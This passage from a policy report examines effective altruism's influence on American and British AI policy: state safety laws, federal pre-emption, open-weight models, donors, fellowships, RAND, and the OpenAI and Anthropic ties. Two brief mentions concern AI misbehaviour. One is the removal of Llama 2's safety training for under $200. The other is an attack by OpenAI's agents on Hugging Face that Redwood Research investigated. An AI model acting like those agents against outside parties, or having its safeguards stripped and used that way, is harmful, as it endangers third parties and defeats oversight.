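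The two camps are closer on theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to steal them and described five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control exports of weights through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but only for the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The Action Plan instead asks agencies to help companies defend themselves against hackers and disloyal employees. Hawks and effective altruists both have reason to ask for more protection than this, because a stolen model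 ends an American lead and any extra time that lead might have allowed for safety work.

In IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the plan's support for evaluations but called the plan unbalanced because it also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. The Center is a civil liberties group whose priorities differ from those of effective altruists.

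### California's two bills and the laws that followed

Effective altruists' support for state regulation put them in open conflict with much of the AI industry, and later with the White House. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Scott Alexander supported it. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic concluded after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

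Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act three months later, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models that cost over $100 million and took over 10²⁶ operations to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as SB 53 |
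| Safety plan | Required | Required and public | Required and public |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

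The surviving laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. These disclosures let researchers compare a company's conduct with its published plan, and they inform the state about accidents. But a company could publish a weak plan, follow it and legally release a dangerous model. The largest fine under SB 53 for a single violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

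Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by their size and cost, although a smaller model in a sensitive role might be more dangerous. This objection gets stronger as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about an eighth as many, and so fall below the threshold. Supporters can reply that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models and that regulators can lower the threshold later. But regulators would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would subject smaller companies to the rules.

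Erwin also raises the common objection that licences for AI development would protect large companies by shutting out small ones. That is a fair objection to licences, but SB 53 requires none, and its revenue threshold exempts start-ups from most of its duties. Its disclosure duties fall most heavily on the companies that could best afford to lobby for rules that hurt their competitors.

Other states have taken up similar ideas, including Illinois in SB 315. Utah's HB 286, from Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google salesman, would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told Utah's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in that chamber. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary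 by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. His record makes it hard to describe such rules simply as a project of effective altruists.

### Federal pre-emption

The administration favours pre-emption, a national rule that overrides state AI laws or forbids states to pass them. Supporters say companies can't follow fifty different rulebooks and still outpace China. According to industry figures in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA's economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, almost all of it from extra tax revenue if companies adopted AI faster. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

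The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than those totals make it seem. California and New York cover nearly the same few companies and require nearly the same documents, and a developer can comply with both by reporting every incident within the shorter deadline. The complaint is stronger for consumer rules, because states define AI products differently and the rules also apply to small firms.

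| Date | Attempt to limit state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a Justice Department team to challenge state laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | Legal disputes continue |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
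| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development | 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar some new state duties on developers | One of its sponsors is rewriting it |

The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange, which partly explains why groups worried about catastrophe opposed it alongside child-safety campaigners and forty state attorneys general. The March framework offered little more. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) lists its seven areas as child protection, community safeguards, copyright, free speech, innovation, the workforce and pre-emption. None of these headings refers to catastrophic accidents or loss of control. Smith instead criticises the framework for ignoring bias, privacy and transparency.

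The executive order also has a legal weakness. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports privacy campaigner Alan Butler's argument that a president can't cancel state laws without Congress. Still, the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make states weaken their laws. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

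Effective altruists do not favour state regulation on principle. Muehlhauser proposed national rules in 2023, and a federal regulator would be better placed to test models for dangers that involve secret information about weapons. Effective altruists mainly care whether the national rule is as strong as the state laws it replaces. The House draft of June 2026, which proposed preempting state laws for three years, shows how hard it is to trade those laws for a national rule of equal strength. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Fiefia objected to the three-year term, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

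Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the draft's ideas into the FRONTIER Act, which was still the leading federal bill on frontier safety in early December. As Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains, developers of the most advanced models would have to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. In return, states could not add their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reports. The audits would go beyond what SB 53 requires, so someone focused on catastrophic risk could reasonably accept this exchange.

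On 19 November Trahan proposed a version with "floor" pre-emption, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. According to Lau and colleagues, she also wants companies to disclose and audit the use of AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Her version would suit most effective altruists better, but it would give the industry much less of the national uniformity it wants, and Trump could veto it.

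### Open-weight models

The Action Plan strongly supports open-weight models, which anyone can download. FedScoop (2025) quotes the plan's argument that such models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic" value. The administration wants the free models that universities, companies and foreign governments build on to be American. GZERO Media judges that China is ahead in this area, which gives the administration a reason to move quickly. The plan also promises developers better access to computing power and encourages small businesses to adopt open models.

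The main effective altruist argument for limiting open release is that nobody can undo it. A company can correct a closed model, refuse service to a criminal or switch the model off, but it has no such control over copies on other people's computers. Users can also remove a released model's safeguards. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. That year the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. They accepted that open release had done a great deal of good, but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release this way. For those models, they recommended giving outside researchers controlled access or releasing the model in stages.

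Some people who share the worry about catastrophe still value open models. Independent researchers need access to weights to study how models work inside, and a company can withdraw access to a closed model at any time. Open models also spread power, which would make the coups that Davidson and his co-authors fear harder. But as models become more capable, both the danger of misuse and the value of exclusive control grow, so greater capability does not automatically favour either open or closed models.

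Biden administration officials reviewed the evidence in July 2024 and decided against restricting open models for the time being, but recommended watching for new dangers. Such a decision should depend on how much a release adds to what people can already get. An American limit on open models at or below the level of the best Chinese ones would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could download the Chinese models instead. A limit on much stronger models might help, but only until Chinese companies caught up and released equally strong ones.

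National policy also conflicts with itself. The government restricts chip exports to make it harder for China to train the best models, but it also encourages American companies to publish models that China can then get for free. Chip controls would still limit how many copies Chinese companies could run, but they wouldn't stop anyone from studying or modifying the weights. Muehlhauser's list, by contrast, included a proposal for export controls on frontier models themselves, which would have applied to every foreign country. A narrower rule might satisfy more people. The government could test the strongest open models before release, since testing them afterwards would be too late to change anything.

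### Agreement, division and opposition

| Policy | What the administration wants | Common view among effective altruists | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the newest chips | Keep China from buying or renting them in large numbers | Support, often with stricter enforcement and location checks | Agreement |
| H200 sales to China | Allow controlled sales to help American chipmakers | Mostly against, because sales shorten the lead | Opposition |
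| Faster permits and more power | Build data centres quickly | For, if a lead buys safety; against, if any extra speed adds risk | Division |
| Genesis Mission | Use AI to speed up research | Favourable to narrow scientific tools, wary of biology and automated AI research | Division |
| Government testing | Voluntary tests focused on national security | Support for the tests, though many want them to be compulsory | Agreement on the aim |
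| Protection of model weights | Help companies prevent theft | Support, with higher standards | Agreement |
| State laws on frontier models | Prevent or override them | Support, partly because federal rules are missing | Opposition |
| A single national law | Light duties that replace state rules | Acceptable if it is at least as strong as the laws it replaces | Division |
| Open-weight models | Make American ones the world standard | Little objection to today's weaker models, but some want limits on the most capable | Division |

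## How money and staff carry these views into government

Critics of effective altruism often point out that the movement's donors funded an official's former think tank, or the fellowship that placed an adviser in a senator's office. Grant records prove many such ties, but they rarely show that the donor and the adviser planned anything together, and they can't show that a government would have decided differently without those ties. An accusation of influence can mean any of these three things, and each needs different evidence.

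### The donors

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, largely on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, with the largest share going to global health.

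AI receives much less. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts Coefficient's grants for AI safety research and AI governance at about $336 million since 2014, or 12 percent of Coefficient's total. That sum may be out of date, since *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) had already reported more than $330 million by October 2023. Neither figure separates policy from technical research. The table lists some of the larger grants to groups that advise the American government.

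| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million, then $42 million | Starting and expanding a think tank at Georgetown University |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowships | $2.9 million | Paying the first fellows |
| 2023 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million | Supporting the institute |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
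| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Several projects of its chief executive's choice |
| 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | General support |

The early sums come mainly from a 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Washington Examiner reported both Horizon figures, and the last two rows come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The grants total about $149 million, almost two thirds of which went to CSET. The total is a little under half of the $336 million, but less than 4 percent of everything the couple has given. These percentages are only a rough guide to how much of the money went to policy, because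 the table leaves out other policy grants and includes money for biosecurity and for research on China.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a second source of money. Most of its funding comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and a changing group of outside recommenders helps to decide who gets it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had no time to investigate all the promising applications seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb. Donors who choose this way can decide which kinds of people get money, but they can't direct what those people do with it. Smaller grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave just under $35 million in more than 820 grants, an average of about $43,000. EA Funds announced its successor in August 2026 in *EA Funds is launching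 the Transformative AI Fund*.

### What the collapse of FTX changed

For most of 2022 the movement expected to have a third large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had made billions from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He launched the FTX Future Fund that February and planned to give at least $100 million within the year. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. The Stanford Review reports that $17.9 million of the fund's money went to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing global risks.

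FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from its customers. The fund's staff resigned. Many recipients never got the money they were promised, and others had to return what they had received. The charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to repay about $27 million, and the Alignment Research Center, a safety group, promised to return $1.25 million. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The bankruptcy administrators sold that stake for about $1.3 billion in 2024 to repay creditors, so none of the proceeds went to the movement's causes.

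The collapse left effective altruists more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna and made the label embarrassing. Daniel Colson, who had once helped run a project to start effective altruist student groups at every college, founded the AI Policy Institute in 2023 and, according to Matsakis, tried to distance himself from the movement. People's ties to the movement are now harder to interpret, because those who drop the label may have changed their views or may only want to avoid the association.

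The movement's influence in Washington kept growing after the FTX scandal. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and officials suddenly wanted advice about AI. Several think tanks opened in 2023 to provide it, some without Moskovitz's money. Colson said that anonymous donors in technology and finance had funded his institute, and Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded Harvard's effective altruist student group, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself.

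### Careers in government

In June 2017, Jason Matheny, who then ran IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, argued for government careers to an effective altruist audience. He said that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" (Matheny, 2017). Junior budget staff often influence decisions worth billions of dollars, and he reasoned that a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation. Programme managers at research agencies, typically in their thirties, may each have tens of millions to spend. He suggested spending two to five years in government. He also said that contractors and think tanks can shape policy, citing as one example the conservative Heritage Foundation's influence on the first Trump administration.

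The talk shows that Matheny wanted more effective altruists in government. In September 2025 an unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since carried out a plan to "infiltrate" think tanks and government with people who feared AI. But Matheny gave the talk openly, the movement published the transcript, and he discussed malaria, animal welfare and nuclear war as well as AI. *Why more EAs should work in government*, a later post on the movement's forum, suggests that at least 20% of effective altruists choosing a career should go into government.

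Matheny founded Georgetown's CSET in 2019 and worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes how he recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan then helped design limits on chip exports to China.

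Republican Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements let large AI companies shape policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. As the Washington Examiner itself notes, donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared employer doesn't show that a donor gave instructions. But a donor can change policy without instructing anyone. If a foundation pays for dozens of experts who favour chip controls, a president who wants an expert is more likely to hire one of them.

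### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and usually pays their salaries. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that it "builds pipelines into public service" for people who work on new technology. In 2023 its fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators leading on AI legislation, and for Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

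Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement hid where the fellows came from. Zwetsloot answered that Horizon doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or send fellows to particular offices.

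In August 2022, while the programme was still starting up, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But in the same document it promised ideological diversity and said that candidates need not share any worldview. The fellows do seem to disagree with one another. Some have published essays attacking predictions of an AI apocalypse, and the Heritage Foundation has recruited from the programme.

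The best-known possible case of a fellow changing policy is the GAIN AI Act, the bill to give American chip buyers priority. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in August 2025, after his office had hosted a Horizon fellow. His staff did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. The bill never became law, so even if the fellow had written all of it, it would not show that a fellow changed a government decision. Other fellows worked less on AI than their title suggests. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

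Horizon has older rivals that also place fellows in government, but for different reasons. TechCongress, whose founder copied a programme that brings doctors to Capitol Hill, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). About two thirds of its fellows moved into public service or nonprofit work afterwards. Congress relies on outsiders because it has few technical experts of its own, and both Horizon's supporters and its critics attribute the movement's reach to this shortage. If Congress hired and paid its own experts, it would depend less on any donor.

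### RAND and Biden's executive order

In 2022, Matheny became head of RAND, a research organisation that works mainly for the government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $26 million the next year, if the grants in the table are all separate. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists more than 380 funders and describes most of its research as work for public bodies and other nonprofits, so Open Philanthropy could not control RAND as a whole. Open Philanthropy's support probably mattered much more to RAND's work on advanced AI, which few other clients requested at the time.

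In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, sent several people a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He asked them to keep it off the public internet, and RAND explained that it was unfinished. He also wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Congress did not adopt a licensing system.

RAND had more success with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Among other things, the order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. A few days before the signing, Matheny told RAND staff that their analysis had informed a "key executive action" due the following week.

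The order's critics think RAND did far more than advise. In September 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding an account of RAND's role. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting rules. He added that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate panel in September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson had described the organization's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, and that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked.

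These accounts are compatible if RAND's researchers drafted language at the White House's request and Matheny himself did not. Cruz's letter wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company owns or funds it. The letter also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but he had left it at the end of 2023, according to VentureBeat.

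The match between Biden's AI order and RAND's six recommendations is the best evidence that people close to the movement changed the wording of an American policy, but it doesn't show that they caused the policy. Seven AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that outsiders could test their models. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a magazine profile, credits Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, with leading the work. Reed's main fear was that people would no longer be able to tell what was real. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counts 150 requirements in the order, and most deal with subjects other than catastrophe, such as jobs, privacy, discrimination and the government's own use of AI. Without RAND, Biden would probably still have signed an order, perhaps with weaker or vaguer rules for the largest models.

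### OpenAI's board

Effective altruists have also tried to influence AI companies directly. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research it funded. It thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research.

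The page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some people in the same circles disliked the deal. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI mainly gained a safety-minded funder's approval.

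Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI, but nobody has published a convincing answer. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a forum thread, one commenter wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that it is hard to show what any board member changed. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

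On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Many people blamed effective altruism because, as VentureBeat reported, all three outside directors had connections to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of a British effective altruist charity. Adam D'Angelo's connections were much weaker, the best known being that he sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

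Those three needed a fourth vote on the six-member board to remove Altman. It came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had complained about Altman's conduct. A law firm that investigated for the company reported in March 2024 that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because it was worried about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including some about safety procedures. Concern about AI risk may have made the directors less willing to tolerate being misled, but the public record doesn't support the claim that a movement ordered the dismissal.

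Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The movement's sympathisers had less formal power over OpenAI than before they used it.

### Anthropic and the movement

Anthropic's ties are closer and have lasted longer. Tallinn led its first large investment round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, now works there. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Dario Amodei has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and that another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. In February 2026 nearly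 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

The Amodeis say they are not members of the effective altruism movement. Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term and thought it a little outdated. Critics found this hard to believe given her marriage and her colleagues' backgrounds. She may be accurately describing how she sees herself, but the ties still exist, and a company that wants officials to trust it would do better to describe them fully.

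People and organisations with these ties have disagreed about AI policy. In 2023 Matheny recommended licences for advanced AI, and so did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. That June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The next year the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, another recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, co-sponsored SB 1047, while Anthropic demanded amendments before it would say anything favourable about the bill. Nobody has produced evidence that these disagreements were staged to hide coordination, though they could have been.

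### Capture, crowding out and hidden interests

The most serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only a few large companies could cope with a licensing system, so experts funded by Open Philanthropy might entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller companies, which build less dangerous systems.

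Raji's point holds for a licence that every developer needs, and Levine's holds for rules with a high threshold, like those in SB 53. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, so they probably did not expect it to protect them.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic made the accusation more plausible. The stake was worth about $500 million by late 2025, under 5 percent of his personal fortune. He had promised in 2023 to give any profit to charity, and in early 2025 he moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. In October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that part of the proceeds would pay for bednets. Moskovitz therefore won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but his charities will, so the people who recommend grants still have a reason to want the company to succeed. However, many of their grants support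 people who want to slow AI companies down, which would make the stake less valuable.

Some of the overlapping roles would raise conflict-of-interest concerns in any field. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board when he recommended the $10.5 million gift to RAND in October 2023. Matheny, who could spend the money as he chose, had joined Anthropic's trust the month before. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said the same of Matheny. But people can favour an organisation they help to govern even if they have no financial interest in it.

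This conflict of interest will probably grow. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which Transformer calculated would come to $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given in its history. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has also pledged 5 percent of its shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) discusses Redwood Research, a safety group that helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If safety groups come to depend mainly on Anthropic shares, they will find it harder to criticise Anthropic, and OpenAI will be able to dismiss their criticism more easily.

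Critics also complain that talk of extinction leaves officials no time for the harm AI does now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write a White House blueprint on AI and civil rights, said that Congress might focus on AI only once and should not use that chance on "speculative science fiction". Ian Bremmer, who runs the risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that once people take the end of the world seriously, every other risk looks trivial.

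The 2023 executive order dealt at length with both catastrophic risk and harms such as bias, which counts against the complaint that attention to the first crowds out the second. Congress passed no broad law on either, and that is hard to blame on a lack of attention to one of them. The complaint is more convincing about money. A young researcher can now get a scholarship, a fellowship and a job by studying catastrophic risk, and no donor of similar size pays for the same path into work on bias or privacy. That is a reason for other donors to fund such work, but it doesn't make the existing grants harmful.

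Defenders of the movement also reply that the other side spends more. Meta alone reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) shows that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman and other rich people in AI fund philanthropic agendas of their own. But direct lobbying is the wrong comparison for a donor who mostly pays for experts. CSET's $97 million, spread over several years, bought a kind of access that lobbyists seldom have, because officials treat a university think tank as neutral. That trust makes disclosure important. Open Philanthropy publishes most of its grants, often with its reasons, which is more than many donors do, but a senator's aide who reads a briefing may still not know who paid its author.

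Some officials resent the suggestion that anyone fooled them. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that the department had worked on AI safety long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles".

### How long the influence lasted in Britain

The British government changed direction faster than the US government. In March 2023, a government policy paper dismissed existential risks from AI as "high impact, low probability". By the autumn, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had created a £100 million taskforce, was warning about these risks in speeches, and was preparing an international summit on the most advanced models.

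People with links to effective altruism were involved throughout. Ian Hogarth, the investor who ran the taskforce, had put money into Anthropic and had warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI". Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations had received money from effective altruist donors. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, had argued at an effective altruist conference in London for sending people into government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had received money from Tallinn's fund, presented a paper on regulating frontier models to Sunak's advisers, and one of its staff arranged to work part-time in the technology department.

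The government denied that the movement had shaped its policy and said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and effective altruist, thought ministers began to listen because events had made his colleagues' case more believable, not because the lobbying had improved. His colleagues had been making that case for years before ChatGPT amazed the public, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the heads of the leading companies signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

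Hogarth's appointment nevertheless seems to have made a difference. The taskforce's original job was to build up Britain's own AI capability, but it turned towards safety after he arrived. After a minister chose him, £100 million went to a different purpose, which is closer to a changed decision than most of the American examples. Hogarth didn't have to be an effective altruist for this to happen, as long as he found the argument convincing.

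At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tested companies' new models. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In January 2025 its government published a plan to use AI for economic growth. The following month it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at a summit in Paris, and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

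Clifford, whom critics had described as a route for effective altruist ideas, wrote the growth plan that replaced the focus on catastrophe. This suggests that his links to the movement were a poor guide to what he would recommend. The renamed institute kept its staff and most of its work, but ministers told it to stop studying bias and free speech and to concentrate on threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The renaming therefore set back effective altruists less than it set back the people who had accused them of drawing attention away from present harms.

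Something similar happened in the United States. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, but the institute that tests models survived under a new name. Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes another group of researchers who spent the summer working on AI governance in Washington. Replacing the people who know how to test a model takes much longer than cancelling an order, and most of them learned to do it in organisations that effective altruists funded or admired.

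## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

The Trump administration's conflict with effective altruism grew out of its conflict with Anthropic. In 2025 Trump's AI adviser accused the company of frightening politicians into regulating its competitors, and in early 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, officials began attacking the effective altruism movement as a whole.

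### Sacks's charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech in which he called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and said it frightened him. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

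Anthropic had opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and had endorsed California's SB 53 a few weeks before Sacks's post. Amodei replied that the company agreed with most of the AI Action Plan and would prefer a national standard to state laws. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, so the complaint about start-ups does not apply to that law, though it could still apply to other state bills.

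Sacks also suggested that the fear was a pretence. Amodei had co-written a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, so he did not invent the worry to protect the company. Anthropic could still profit from rules that follow from his warnings, even if he believes them.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later asked to use the company's model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons. He also said the law already lets agencies buy detailed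 records of Americans' movements, which AI could combine on a huge scale.

The Pentagon's request was reasonable, because armed forces don't normally let a manufacturer decide how they use a weapon. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company if it disliked Anthropic's terms, and it went much further. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which lets the government keep a company's products out of its own work and its contractors' work. He blamed effective altruism, saying that its "sanctimonious rhetoric" had served to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Nolan and Forlini). Many people who have never heard of effective altruism also oppose mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

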